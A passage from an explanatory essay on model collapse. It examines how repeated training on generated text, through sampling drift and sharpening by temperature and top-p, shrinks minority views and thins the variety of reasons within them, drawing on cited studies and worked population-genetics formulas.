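The compliance figures are more convincing, but other work suggests that compliance depends on the type of request. *Templated or fully synthetic?* (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT 5.4 mini took whichever side a writing request specified. When users asked for information or for the model's opinion, its replies were much less one-sided, although they still leaned towards the stance the user had expressed. A person who hints at a minority view while asking a factual question will therefore get less text in its favour than one who requests an essay arguing for it.

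*POW* (2025) used indirect tasks to test which political positions models express without being asked for them. It reports that most models seem incapable of articulating the perspectives of the authoritarian left or the liberal right, which appears to contradict all this. But a model could fail such a test and still write a competent libertarian manifesto on request.

A request can also name a group and leave the view open, but this works less well. *Demographic Pluralism* (2026) compared models' predictions with survey answers from different countries. In one of its two datasets, no answer had more than 60 per cent support in 56.8 per cent of the question-country pairs. Models prompted directly still put too much probability on one answer. In one case, the most popular survey answer had only 30 per cent support, but the model concentrated its prediction on a single option. Naming the country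 sets the context, but a minority view within that country remains rare in that context.

Majer and colleagues varied the requests by assigning personas to the models. They grouped the sentences of human book reviews into recurring points and checked how many of these points appeared in generated reviews. With personas, coverage rose from 41 to 66 per cent for GPT-4.1 mini and from 72 to 98 per cent for a small version of Google's Gemini 2.5. They then grouped whole reviews by the combination of points they made. Even with personas, the five models tested covered only 34 to 50 per cent of these groups, against 98 per cent for a separate set of human reviews. The personas brought back many of the individual points, but far fewer of the combinations in which human readers make them. The second measure is crude because each book had only five groups. None of the personas told the model what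 to think of the book.

Even when explicitly asked for a view, a model may reproduce it poorly. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) cites evidence that models instructed to imitate particular viewpoints are often inconsistent or stereotyped. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026), models' new versions of human texts sometimes took the opposite stance, disproportionately in the direction of the model's own bias. Requesting a view can therefore preserve the view's share while reducing the variety within it, or add a text to the other side.

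Models can also become worse at following such requests. Dierking and colleagues trained models on questions about everyday choices, such as whether to plan a trip in detail or leave it open, in which each answer reflects one end of a scale of cultural values. They trained each model towards only one end, then tested whether it chose that end by default and whether it could still answer from either end when instructed.

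The models were highly steerable at first. The favoured answer came to dominate their default replies early in the first pass through the training data, and the models became steadily worse at giving the opposing answer on request, even on topics absent from training. By the end, Meta's Llama-3.1 almost never followed both instructions successfully on multiple-choice questions. When models answered in their own words, the decline came later, and some could still argue for a position after they had stopped choosing it from a list.

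Most of the failures occurred because the models could no longer tell which answer matched the view in the instruction, not because they refused. When the team trained the Llama models briefly on that matching task alone, success at following both instructions rose above 90 per cent, while the default answers changed little. The matching questions closely resembled the test instructions, which may explain part of the recovery.

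The conditions were deliberately extreme, with every training example in the main experiments favouring the same side. A corpus in which a tenth of the texts still argue for a view is much less one-sided. The team also ran each configuration only once. Each model went through one course of training, not successive rounds on generated text, so the experiments don't show whether recursive training would have the same effect. If it did, requests would protect a view less with each round. In the example about eating meat, if the success rate of direct requests fell from 95 to 50 per cent, the guaranteed share would fall from 9.5 to 5 per cent, even with just as many people asking.

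## What repeated sampling does to a view's share

A model could follow every request well and still not pass on the shares of views it learned. Suppose each model's chance of expressing a view equals that view's share of its training texts, and developers sample from it without favouring likely words or discarding anything. Under these ideal conditions, called neutral resampling, a view's share changes only by chance. Each model learns from a limited number of its predecessor's texts, and a sample rarely matches its source exactly.

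### The proof for a histogram

Shumailov and colleagues prove their simplest result for a histogram with a finite number of states. The proof also applies to opinions if each state stands for a view on some question and the sample is M texts on that question.

In each round, a developer draws M texts, and the next model gives each view a probability equal to its fraction of those texts. A view with a probability of 1/M or less is in the tail, and the sample can easily miss it. If the probability is a tenth of 1/M, the sample has about a 90 per cent chance of missing the view. A view missing from the sample gets probability zero, so no later model in the series can produce it.

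In their preprint, Shumailov and colleagues illustrate this with two distributions that have the same two peaks but tails of different thickness. Once every outcome with a probability below 1/M is removed, the two can't be told apart. Actual sampling doesn't always remove these outcomes. A view with a probability of a tenth of 1/M usually disappears, but if it turns up once, its share jumps to 1/M, ten times what it was.

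Views with shares above 1/M can also disappear eventually. Their shares keep changing, and in every round there is some chance, perhaps extremely small, that all M texts express the same view. The next model then produces only that view, as does every model after it. Such a series is called a Markov chain, because each step depends only on the one before, and the single-view state is called "absorbing", because the chain cannot leave it. With unlimited rounds, such a chain is certain to end in an absorbing state.

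A view's chance of being the only one left at the end equals its original share, q. Sampling doesn't change a view's expected share, so if the whole series were run thousands of times from the same start, the average share across the runs would stay at q in every round. By the end, the share in each run is either 0 or 1, so the average can be q only if the view has taken over in a fraction q of the runs. A view that starts at 10 per cent therefore has a one in ten chance of taking over and a nine in ten chance of disappearing.

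The *Nature* article gives the probability of losing a state "at some generation" as 1 − q, where q is the state's initial share. A view with a 10 per cent share therefore has a 90 per cent risk of being lost over unlimited rounds. With a sample of 1,000 texts, its risk in the next round is less than 1 in 10^45. The article's argument that rare states vanish at once applies to a 10 per cent view only if the sample size, M, is 10 or less.

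### The same process in population genetics

Geneticists have studied this process for about a century. In the Wright–Fisher model, each generation replaces the last, the population stays the same size, and each gene copy comes from a randomly chosen copy in the previous generation. Even if no variant of the gene helps or harms its carriers, the variants' frequencies change randomly from generation to generation, which geneticists call drift. *Fisher's historic 1922 paper On the dominance ratio* credits Ronald Fisher with bringing the mathematics of these chance changes into evolutionary biology.

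In model collapse, the "population" is the set of texts on which the next model trains, and each text's view corresponds to a gene variant. Riis (2026), in *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems*, proves that this analogy is exact when a model reproduces word frequencies and each round replaces the whole corpus. *Model Collapse in the Self-Consuming Chain of Diffusion Finetuning* (2024) described the connection as largely overlooked. Gilestro (2026), in *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence*, traces the connection to a 2012 paper on chains of learners and compares the effect to rare surnames dying out in small villages even though nothing selects against them.

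If a view has share p, the number of texts that express it in the next sample follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in M tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability p. It follows that:

expected share after t rounds = p

variance of the share after t rounds = p(1 − p) × [1 − (1 − 1/M)^t]

chance of missing the view in one round = (1 − p)^M

The variance formula follows from a theorem in *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (Seddik, Chen and colleagues, 2024), which analyses a simplified language model that chooses the next token in a fixed context. Applied to two opposing views, the theorem concerns the chance that two randomly chosen texts disagree, which is 2p(1 − p). In effect, each new text takes its view from a random text in the previous round. Two new texts draw on the same old text with probability 1/M, in which case they must agree, so each round multiplies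 the expected disagreement by 1 − 1/M. Since the expected share stays fixed, any fall in the expected value of p(1 − p) is matched by an equal rise in the variance of the share between runs.

### An example with 1,000 texts

The following figures are hypothetical. Each round has 1,000 texts on a question, each model trains only on the previous model's texts, and the conditions for neutral resampling hold.

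| | 10% view | 1% view | 0.1% view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texts expressing it in the first sample, on average | 100 | 10 | 1 |
| Chance of missing it in one round | less than 1 in 10^45 | about 1 in 23,000 | 37% |
| Share after ten rounds, with standard deviation | 10% ± 3 points | 1% ± 1 point | 0.1% ± 0.3 points |
| Chance that it disappears within ten rounds | less than 1 in 30 million | about 18% | about 84% |
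| Mean number of rounds until one side is alone | about 650 | about 112 | about 16 |
| Chance that it disappears in the end | 90% | 99% | 99.9% |

The figures for ten rounds come from a result in Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*. For small shares, the chance that a view has disappeared by round k is approximately:

exp(−M × p × g_k), where g_1 = 1 and each later g is 1 − exp(−the previous g)

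After ten steps, g_10 ≈ 0.172. The formula describes family lines, in which each text passes its view to one text on average in the next round, but quite often to none. After ten rounds, there is about an 84.2 per cent chance that the line from any given text in the first sample has died out. A view disappears when all its lines have died out. The chance of that is about 0.842^10, or 18 per cent, for a view that starts with ten texts, and negligible for one that starts with a hundred.

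A view's risk of disappearing depends much more on the number of texts that express it, M × p, than on its share, over many rounds as in a single one. A view with a share of one in 100,000 would be about as safe in a sample of a million texts as a 1 per cent view is in a sample of a thousand. Suresh and colleagues conclude that the time it takes to forget a word grows roughly in proportion to how often it occurred in the original corpus, and that relatively frequent words and phrases may last for very many rounds. The same arithmetic applies to views if models reproduce the views' shares as faithfully as the theory assumes.

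The mean times in the table come from a classic formula of population genetics, which Ferretti and Ribeca (2023), in *Allelic Entropy and Times until Loss or Fixation of Neutral Polymorphisms*, derive in a new way:

mean rounds until one of two views is alone = −2M × [p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p)]

The formula is an approximation for large samples. For the 10 per cent view it gives 650 rounds, which would take 325 years if a developer completed one every six months. With a million texts on the question instead of a thousand, it would take a thousand times as long.

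A question may also have many small views and no majority. Ferretti and Ribeca point out that pooling all the other variants doesn't affect the one of interest, so the two-view figures apply to any view compared with all the others combined. If ten views each started with a tenth of the 1,000 texts, then on average the nine that disappeared would last about 510 rounds, and the remaining view would take about 1,900 rounds to fill all the texts.

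### No bias, but unequal risks

Chance alone doesn't lower a small view's expected share. The 10 per cent view is expected to have 10 per cent of the texts after one round or a thousand. If a study found that minority views shrank on average across many questions, neutral resampling alone would not explain the result.

Yet a small view is far more likely to disappear than a large one. After ten rounds, the 0.1 per cent view is missing from about 84 per cent of runs. Its average share across all runs is still 0.1 per cent, because in the other 16 per cent of runs its share has grown to an average of about 0.63 per cent.

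The same trade-off holds across questions. If 1,000 questions each had a majority view at 90 per cent and a minority view at 10 per cent, then after enough rounds of neutral resampling the minority view would have taken over on about 100 questions and vanished from about 900. The average share of the minority views would still be close to 10 per cent, but each question would have only one view left. If the same group of people held the minority view every time, they would lose their view on about 900 questions even though the resampling was unbiased.

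Very small views are true statistical tails, and one with a single text in the sample will probably disappear within a few rounds. Over one round, only views with a handful of texts are at much risk, but larger views become vulnerable as the rounds continue. Over ten rounds, a view with 20 texts has about a 3 per cent chance of disappearing, and one with 30 has about a 0.6 per cent chance. *First-Extinction Law for Resampling Processes* (Benati, Londei and colleagues, 2025) approximates the chance of disappearance by round t as exp(−2Mp/t), where Mp is the number of texts the view starts with. The approximation becomes more accurate over many rounds. By this formula, even a view with 100 texts has about a 14 per cent chance of disappearing within 100 rounds.

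### Tests of the theory and ways to slow drift

Benati and colleagues mainly studied how long it takes for the first of many states to disappear. In simulations with 100 states and a million samples per round, this took 45.6 rounds on average, close to the 46.4 their theory predicted. They then tested the theory on a small neural network that learned to predict sequences over 30 states and retrained on its own predictions. With 100,000 samples per round, the first state disappeared after about 311 rounds on average over 100 repetitions, and the spread of times closely matched the theory. Sampling noise explained nearly all of the result, at least in this setting. However, the network was tiny, and its 30 states were much simpler than opinions in prose.

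Gilestro found larger departures from the theory in other networks. Two networks that generated sequences gave some probability to items absent from their training data, so they lost variety more slowly than the Wright–Fisher model predicts. An image generator concentrated on its most common outputs and lost variety faster. In networks like the first two, a view missing from one sample can return, because the next model may still give it a small probability. But such a view may appear too rarely for anyone to notice, and Gilestro warns that counting the surviving items overstates how well such a network preserves variety.

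Seddik and colleagues prove only wide limits on the number of rounds until a single outcome has all the probability. With 1,000 samples and a 90–10 split, the limits are about 360 and 180,000. Their simulations suggest that the true number grows roughly in proportion to the sample size, which agrees with Ferretti and Ribeca's formula. They regard training only on the last model's output as a worst case that is unlikely in practice. Mixing in human text, for example, changes the outcome considerably.

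Drift also slows when each round replaces only part of the corpus. Under Riis's formula, replacing a tenth of the corpus with newly generated text adds a tenth as much variance as replacing all of it. A view missing from the new text still survives in the nine-tenths that remain.

A growing sample can prevent much of the drift. Xu and colleagues show that when the estimates are unbiased, the sample must grow faster than in proportion to the number of rounds to prevent collapse, and that substantial bias requires even faster growth. Ferretti and Ribeca reach a similar result for genes: in an exponentially growing population, drift effectively stops, and several variants may persist forever. If the 1,000 texts in the example doubled every round, the standard deviation of the 10 per cent view's share would never exceed about 1.3 percentage points. Growth doesn't bring back a view that the first,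 smallest sample missed.

### What M means for a real corpus

For a view's share, M is the number of texts on the question, and it can vary from round to round. The smallest rounds matter most. Suppose that a question has 1,000 texts in nine rounds but only 50 in one, perhaps because a developer trains on a small hand-picked set. Biologists call such a drop a bottleneck. After the ten rounds, the standard deviation of a 10 per cent view's share is about 5 percentage points, compared with 3 if every round had 1,000 texts. A 1 per cent view has about a 61 per cent chance of being absent from the sample of 50, more than three times its risk of disappearing over ten full-sized rounds.

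The formulas also assume that the texts are drawn independently, but real texts often aren't. Newspapers reprint agency reports, campaigners post the same letter, and a few prolific people may write most of the posts, as happened with political posts on Twitter. Generated texts can also be dependent, such as when people post the same model answer in many places or a developer takes many answers from a single loaded prompt.

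Geneticists deal with a similar problem by using an effective population size. *Estimating virus effective population size and selection without neutral markers* defines this as the size of an ideal population whose variants would fluctuate as randomly as those in the real one. By analogy, the effective M of a corpus is the number of independent texts that would produce the same fluctuations in a view's share. If texts come in groups of m, and r measures how strongly the views within a group are correlated, survey statisticians would calculate it as:

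effective M = M ÷ [1 + (m − 1) × r]

Suppose the 1,000 texts in the example come in groups of ten in every round. If the members of a group always express the same view, r is 1 and the effective M is 100. After ten rounds, the standard deviation of the 10 per cent view's share is then about 9 points instead of 3, and the view has about a one-in-six chance of disappearing. With a correlation of 0.2, the effective M is 357 and the standard deviation is about 5 points.

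An effective size is useful only if the real process resembles the ideal one, and sampling from a few enormous groups and thousands of single texts may not resemble it. Riis assumes a large collection of independent documents for a related reason. In one very long text, each part depends on what came before, so word frequencies may never settle at the intended values as the text grows.

A view could also disappear faster if the model learns its share separately for different prompts. Seddik and colleagues note that a model with many contexts may have few samples for each, so each context could collapse quickly. Suppose that the 1,000 texts consist of ten answers to each of 100 prompts about the same question, and that the model treats the prompts as unrelated. Then M is 10 for each prompt, and a 10 per cent view is at the edge of the tail. In one round, there is about a 35 per cent chance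 that none of the ten answers to a given prompt expresses the view. After 30 rounds, according to one of Seddik and colleagues' limits, at most about 8 per cent of prompts would be expected to still get answers from both sides.

In this case, about 90 prompts would end up producing only the majority view and about ten only the minority view. A developer who measured only the minority view's overall share would still find it close to 10 per cent. A real language model would lie somewhere between this extreme and a single pool of 1,000 texts, because what it learns from one prompt affects its answers to similar ones.

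## What repeated sampling does to the variety within a view

A view's share is the proportion of texts that express it, regardless of how those texts differ. A thousand essays against eating meat count the same whether they make forty different arguments or repeat one. The share can therefore hold steady for many rounds of sampling while the texts come to use fewer different wordings, reasons and examples.

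Researchers working on image generators drew this distinction before anyone had named model collapse. Generative adversarial networks, an older type of image generator, often produce too narrow a range of pictures even without recursive training. *Black-Box Diagnosis and Calibration on GAN Intra-Mode Collapse* (2021) uses handwritten digits to illustrate two forms of the problem. In inter-mode collapse, the generator never draws some of the digits. In intra-mode collapse, it draws all ten, but each in only a few styles. The disappearance of a whole view resembles inter-mode collapse, while the loss of variety within a view resembles intra-mode collapse.

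### Why a minority view thins faster

Suppose a view has a share p of the texts on a question, and a fraction r of the view's texts contain a particular wording, reason or example. That item's probability among all the texts on the question is p × r. In one round of neutral resampling with M texts:

chance of missing the item = (1 − p × r)^M

If a question divides opinion 90 to 10, a sample of 1,000 texts will contain about 900 from the majority view and 100 from the minority. When an item appears in 1 per cent of the majority's texts, about nine texts in the sample will contain it, and the chance of missing it is about 0.01 per cent. When an item appears in 1 per cent of the minority's texts, an average of one text will contain it, and the chance of missing it is 37 per cent.

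The majority view also has tails. An item found in 0.05 per cent of the majority's texts is absent from the sample about 64 per cent of the time, compared with about 95 per cent for an item equally rare within the minority view.

The gap persists over many rounds. Suresh and colleagues extend their formula for the loss of one item to a whole vocabulary by adding up every item's chance of survival. The table shows this sum for two views that each start with 100 examples, where each example appears in 1 per cent of its view's texts.

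| | Majority view (90%) | Minority view (10%) |
|---|---|---|
| Texts expressing the view, on average | 900 | 100 |
| Texts containing a given example, on average | 9 | 1 |
| Chance that the example disappears in one round | 0.01% | 37% |
| Chance that it disappears within ten rounds | 21% | 84% |
| Examples left after ten rounds, out of 100 | about 79 | about 16 |

Over the same ten rounds, the minority view itself would almost certainly survive, probably within a few points of its original share. Someone who tracked only the share would miss the loss of five-sixths of the examples.

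This part of the popular claim is sound. The minority has fewer texts to carry its reasons and examples, so more of them are rare enough that a sample is likely to miss them. The threshold is r = 1/(pM), which here means one in 100 of the minority's texts but one in 900 of the majority's. The effect occurs even if the minority view is not in the tail and nothing in the process favours the majority.

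The minority view loses variety faster than the majority view, by the same factor of nine. Suppose people's requests hold the shares fixed at 900 majority texts and 100 minority texts per round, and each text uses one wording. Wordings within the minority view then drift as views do within a question, but among 100 texts instead of 1,000. The chance that two random minority texts differ in wording falls by one part in 100 each round and halves in about 69 rounds. For the majority, the chance falls by one part in 900 each round and halves in about 624. Requests that name a view can protect its share, but they don't slow this loss unless people also ask for particular reasons.

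The comparison assumes items that are equally common within their own views. If instead every text had a unique example, each view would lose about 37 per cent of its examples in the first round, because an example found in only one text is equally likely to be lost in either view. The majority would have about 569 examples left, and the minority about 63. If the views' shares stayed fixed, the minority view would be down to its last example after roughly 200 rounds on average, and the majority view after roughly 1,800.

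A large enough sample can make these effects of chance unimportant. With a million texts on the question, an example in 1 per cent of the minority's texts would appear in about 1,000 texts, and chance would be very unlikely to remove it even in 200 rounds. Only examples found in fewer than about one in 100,000 of the minority's texts would be at much risk in a single round. Thinning by chance is therefore a danger mainly for views on little-discussed questions, views held by very few people, and material that few of a view's own holders mention.

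### Words, phrases and particulars

The arithmetic assumes that a model can repeat an item but never reinvent it. Riis tested models that nearly meet this assumption. He fitted trigram models, which generate each word based on the two words before it, to the fiction of Arthur Conan Doyle and to works by Jane Austen and Charles Darwin. Each model generated a new corpus to replace the old one, and Riis fitted the next model to that.

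After twelve rounds, 41 to 47 per cent of the original distinct words survived, depending on the author, but only 17 to 21 per cent of the distinct three-word sequences did. A sequence survives only if all three words survive and the model produces them in that order. When a sequence is lost, the model falls back on a shorter context that many other phrases share, so its prose stays fluent but becomes more generic.

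The Doyle corpus, at about four million words, kept a larger share of its words and sequences than the Darwin corpus, at about 356,000. Although the Doyle corpus was eleven times as large, its share for words was only about six percentage points higher, probably because larger corpora also contain more words that occur just once.

The loss is sometimes harmless. In a small trial, Riis added variant spellings to the Austen text and ran the same process. The variants became less common and the standard spellings more common, but rare, correct words declined too. Drift removes a misprint and an unusual argument in the same way if equally few texts contain them.

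Suresh and colleagues sampled a million tokens per round from similar models trained on wikitext2, the corpus used in the OPT-125m experiment. They had derived their formula for single words with no context, but it also predicted survival well in models that use several preceding words.

Modern language models generalize far more than trigram models do, so how well the arithmetic fits depends on the item. They can easily rephrase a sentence they have never seen, and they may arrive at a general reason, such as the suffering of animals, even if the last round's texts happened to omit it. But if no training text mentions the name of a village whose well ran dry, or what a particular family decided about their deaf child, the next model cannot work it out and can at best invent a substitute. Such details behave most like the outcomes in the theory, and they often appear only in a community's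 own writing.

Early experiments with language models support part of this picture. *The Curious Decline of Linguistic Diversity* (2023) trained models repeatedly on synthetic text and tracked the variety of their vocabulary, grammar and meaning. Vocabulary and grammar narrowed more than meaning did, especially in creative tasks, where many different answers are acceptable. This is mildly reassuring, since a view might lose many of its phrasings before it lost its reasons. But the study measured variety across the whole output, so a minority view could lose its reasons with little effect on the average.

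The decline can also start late. *Large Language Models Suffer From Their Own Output* (2023) measured variety by counting the single-character changes needed to turn one generated text into another, adjusted for length. When some generated data was added each round, this measure stayed stable for about ten rounds but had fallen by 68 per cent by round 50, so a check after five or ten rounds would have missed nearly all of the loss. The measure does not show whose views the texts expressed or distinguish changes in spelling from changes in argument.

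### Bags that stopped looking like bags

*Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration* (Zhang, Du and Luhan, 2026) reports the clearest experiment in which a category kept its share while changing internally. Zhang, Du and Luhan trained image generators on an unlabelled mixture of 80 per cent T-shirts and 20 per cent bags from Fashion-MNIST, a standard collection of small images of clothing and accessories.

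Each round used 72 fresh real images and 56 images from the previous generator. Before reusing the generated images, the team added random noise to the short numerical code from which the generator produces each image. The same separate classifier sorted the results in every round. The rare region included every image that it labelled a bag. The core included only the images that it recognized as bags at least as confidently as the median real bag. At the start, about half of the bags were in the core.

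After six rounds, the core had shrunk to 57.4 per cent of its original share, compared with 81.9 per cent without the noise. The usual count showed no loss in the minority class, because the classifier still labelled more than a fifth of the generated images as bags.

The noise hid the loss in two ways. It pushed some T-shirt images across the classifier's boundary, so part of the minority's stable share was T-shirts counted as bags. It also pushed typical bags out of the core. In an average round, the noise raised the proportion of bags among the 56 reused images by 2.26 percentage points and lowered the proportion of core bags by 3.74 points.

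Damage also occurred without the noise. Zhang and colleagues counted a run as a failure if the core ended below half of its original share. With 72 real images per round, about 9 per cent of runs failed without noise and 35 per cent failed with it. When they cut the real images to eight, about 42 per cent failed without noise.

The study is only an analogy for opinions, and one of its results differs from what the sampling theory predicts. Finite sampling removes the rarest items first, which would be the oddest bags. In the study, the most typical bags disappeared and the odd ones multiplied, because random noise scatters images away from wherever they are most crowded. The training sets were also tiny, and the noise experiment used only one pair of classes and one starting share. The warning about counting still applies to opinions. A program that labels texts by stance could report a steady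 10 per cent for a minority view even if some of those texts were garbled versions of the majority's case and few resembled what the view's holders write.

### Model-written arguments for the same position

Arguments can also narrow before any recursive training begins. In *Argument Collapse*, Kim, Chang and colleagues (2026) compared human opinion essays with essays that five models from different companies wrote on the same questions. The human essays included 1,039 responses to 195 debates in the *New York Times* and 448 responses to 61 longer forums in the *Boston Review*. Another model extracted each essay's main argument and supporting reasons, and judged which of them substantially overlapped.

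To study variety within a position, the team picked 16 *New York Times* debates in which at least three human writers and all five models had made the same main argument. They counted a supporting reason as unique if it overlapped with no other reason in a sample from the same group of essays, and they compared samples of equal size. Of the human reasons, 41.0 per cent were unique, compared with 9.1 per cent of the models' reasons when the models had seen only the debate question. In a similar comparison for the *Boston Review*, the figures were 42.2 and 16.3 per cent.

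Better instructions recovered only some of the variety. When the team asked each model for a set of essays that differed as much as possible, the proportion of unique reasons rose to 22.9 per cent. In another version, they gave the models a human writer's main argument, tone and anonymized biography, and asked for an essay from that person's perspective. When one model wrote as several different people, only 18.4 per cent of its reasons were unique on average.

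People also tended to give more specific reasons. They cited a particular hurricane, or named a cheap precaution, such as complex passwords, that would have prevented a data breach. The models tended to give abstract concepts, unnamed research and hedged proposals that balanced several interests. A model can produce such reasons without having read anything specific, and they can replace the particulars in almost any essay on the same side.

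Models can support each side of a debate about as often as people do and still miss many of the arguments people make. In debates with two clear sides, the models supported the proposition in 49.6 per cent of their essays when asked for variety, compared with 49.7 per cent for people. But across all the *New York Times* debates, a typical model asked for variety reproduced only 50 to 55 per cent of the distinct main arguments that people had made. All five models together reproduced 98.1 per cent of the arguments that several people had made, but only 67.8 per cent of those that one person had made. The models did produce some variety, but much of it consisted of arguments that none of the human writers had made.

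Kim and colleagues studied a single round of generation and trained no model on the essays, so their results don't show how fast variety would fall over further rounds. They do suggest that neutral resampling understates the loss in the first step, since models that faithfully reproduced the range of human arguments would not all keep returning to the same few. The human essays may also be an unusually varied standard, because both publications invited their contributors, and an editor who commissions five replies presumably wants them to differ. A model also judged the overlap, although on a sample of main arguments it agreed with each of two human annotators in 93 per cent of cases about whether a pair substantially overlapped.

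The team also tested six automatic evaluators, including reward models trained on people's preferences. All six favoured essays with shared arguments over essays with unique ones in roughly 59 to 75 per cent of debates, though one evaluator's preference for shared human arguments was not statistically significant. If developers used such evaluators to choose training text, rarer arguments would face a disadvantage in addition to the risk of being lost by chance in sampling.

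### When thinning amounts to losing the view

A view can lose some variety in wording without losing anything that matters. If a hundred texts each word the same argument differently and sixteen of those wordings survive, a reader can still learn the argument. Losing sixteen of the twenty reasons for a view is much more serious, even if the remaining texts vary widely in style. Any count of variety therefore has to distinguish reasons from wordings.

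How much loss of variety is acceptable depends on what people need the texts for. A pollster who wants a model to predict how many people oppose a new road needs only the share. A resident deciding whether to support the road needs to know why people oppose it, and a hundred texts saying "no new road" would not help much.

Someone who holds that deafness is not a defect in need of a cure might argue that sign languages are full languages, describe what happened to children in schools that banned signing, and explain how deaf adults judge the operations their parents chose for them. If generated texts kept the claim but dropped this support, the view's share of the texts could stay the same. But hearing parents who learned of the view from those texts could not tell it from stubbornness or answer a doctor's first objection to it.

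A view can also shrink to a single stock reason, which makes it easier to dismiss than a slogan backed by several reasons. If someone refutes that reason, readers may conclude that the view itself has been refuted.

A view may also survive mainly in its opponents' version. People who reject a position often describe it first, and when they outnumber its holders, their descriptions may outnumber the holders' own. Suppose that in the 90–10 example, one minority reason appears in a single minority text and in 18 of the 900 majority texts, which mention it to rebut it. Because 19 texts contain the reason, it has only about a 4 per cent chance of disappearing within ten rounds. A second reason that appears in one minority text and no majority texts has an 84 per cent chance.

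These numbers are invented, and they assume that a model can learn a reason from a text that attacks it. If it can, the reasons that last will tend to be those that opponents chose to answer, which may be the easiest to answer or the most embarrassing. Sampling would still preserve each reason in proportion to how often people mention it, so the bias would come from who mentions it rather than from the sampling. A later model asked to argue for the minority view might then produce a fluent case that few of the view's holders would recognize as theirs.

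In such a case, the view's measured share depends on which texts a researcher counts. If the researcher counts only texts that endorse the view, the share falls as rebuttals replace advocacy. If they count every text that states the position, the share may hold steady or even rise while writing by people who hold the view disappears.

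## When text is generated by favouring likely words

Neutral resampling leaves a model's probabilities as they are, but developers often sharpen them before generating text, which makes likely words even more likely. The next model learns the sharpened probabilities as if they were the real ones, and developers sharpen them again. This pushes a view's share in the same direction every round, whereas under neutral resampling it drifts up or down by chance.

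### Temperature, top-p and beam search

Suppose a model gives three possible next words probabilities of 50, 30 and 20 per cent.

Temperature, written τ, changes all three. The program raises each probability to the power 1/τ, then rescales the results so that they add up to one:

new probability of a word = (old probability)^(1/τ) ÷ the sum of (old probability)^(1/τ) over all the words

At a temperature of 1, the probabilities stay the same. At 0.5, the program squares each probability and rescales the results, giving the three words probabilities of 65.8, 23.7 and 10.5 per cent. As the temperature approaches zero, the probability of the most likely word approaches 100 per cent. Engineers call always choosing that word greedy decoding. Temperatures above 1 make the probabilities more equal.

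Top-p sampling, or nucleus sampling, removes the least likely words. The program goes down the list from the most likely word until the probabilities add up to at least p, then discards the rest and rescales the remaining probabilities. With p at 0.75, it keeps the first two words, with probabilities of 62.5 and 37.5 per cent after rescaling, and the third can't appear. A related method, top-k, keeps a fixed number of words.

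Beam search builds text without random draws. It extends each of a few partial texts by every possible next word, multiplies the probabilities, keeps the most probable results and repeats. It then returns the most probable text it has found, but *Understanding the Properties of Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding in Neural Machine Translation* (2021) reports that this is often not the most probable text under the model.

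Developers have good reasons for sharpening. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019), which introduced nucleus sampling, argued that the low-probability end of a model's word list is unreliable and that drawing from it spoils the text. It also found that beam search makes open-ended writing bland or repetitive. The case for cutting the tail looks weaker for some newer models. In *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling* (2026), some models kept their accuracy as the temperature rose, and for those models no truncation method beat plain temperature sampling at 0.7 or 1.0 on two tests, one of them in mathematics. Truncation did help the more fragile models at a temperature of 1.3.

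### When one word decides the view

In the simplest case, the model answers a question with "yes" or "no", and the rest of the text follows from that word. The figures below are invented and assume that each model learns the new shares exactly and that the samples are large enough for chance not to matter.

| | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% view, temperature 0.7 | 10% | 4.2% | 1.1% | 0.16% |
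| 40% view, temperature 0.7 | 40% | 36% | 30% | 23% |
| 10% view, top-p 0.9 | 10% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 40% view, top-p 0.9 | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% |

Each round at temperature 0.7 raises the odds to the power 1/0.7, or about 1.43. The odds against the 10 per cent view start at 9 to 1 and rise to about 23 to 1, then 89 to 1, then 605 to 1. The 40 per cent view falls more slowly, but its losses grow from about 4 percentage points in the first round to 7 in the third.

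Top-p either removes a view or leaves it unchanged. The 10 per cent view is exactly at the cutoff, because the majority's word reaches 0.9 by itself. *What Do You Get When You Cross Beam Search with Nucleus Sampling?* (2021) describes a slightly different rule, under which the total must exceed p, and this would keep the view. Both rules remove a view at 9 per cent.

Developers often combine the two methods. If the program applies a temperature of 0.7 and then top-p at 0.9, the 40 per cent view shrinks for four rounds and disappears in the fifth, when it drops below the cut-off.

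Sharpening therefore reduces the share of whichever side is less likely, whether or not that side is in the tail. The effect depends on a view's size relative to its rivals. If the 40 per cent view had six rivals with 10 per cent each, one round at temperature 0.7 would raise its share to 55 per cent.

More data delays the loss of a minority view but doesn't prevent it. In the random walk that Xu and colleagues describe, a larger sample shortens the steps but leaves any bias from the estimation procedure in place. With 1,000 texts per round at temperature 0.7, the expected number of texts expressing the 10 per cent view falls below one in the fourth round. With a million texts per round, this happens only two rounds later. Under neutral resampling, even 1,000 texts per round would almost certainly preserve the view through ten rounds.

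A developer can undo the effect of temperature more easily than that of top-p. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) proves that temperature preserves the ranking of outcomes and cannot give any probability to an outcome that has none. In the yes-or-no example, generating one round at a temperature of about 1.43 would raise the view from 4.2 back to 10 per cent, but no temperature could restore it if top-p had cut it to zero. High temperatures can also make text incoherent, as happened with most models at 2.0 in *Expressing Social Emotions* (2026).

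### A cut-off that more text doesn't move

*A Tale of Tails* gives the main theory of what such choices do to later models. It starts from outcomes ranked by how common they are, with probabilities that follow a power law:

p_i ∝ i^(−β)

Here i is the rank, and β, which must be greater than 1, sets how quickly the probabilities fall. Word frequencies follow roughly this pattern. Top-p and top-k cut the tail by removing every outcome beyond some rank k. Temperature narrows it by changing the exponent from β to β/τ, so that at temperatures below 1 rare outcomes become rarer still. (The paper's text attributes the narrowing to temperatures above 1, but its own formula gives the opposite.)

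The cut-off from finite sampling, at a rank of roughly T₀^(1/β) for a sample of T₀ texts, moves outward as the sample grows, but one that a developer has chosen stays where it is. For a simple learner that can only get right what it has already seen, the theory gives:

error ≈ T^(−(1 − 1/β)) + k^(−(β − 1))

T is the number of generated examples in the training set. The first term shrinks as T grows, but the second doesn't depend on T. If β is 1.5 and the cut-off is at rank 1,000, the two terms are equal at about 32,000 examples, and generating many more improves the learner very little. Every further round of recursive training adds another term of the same kind.

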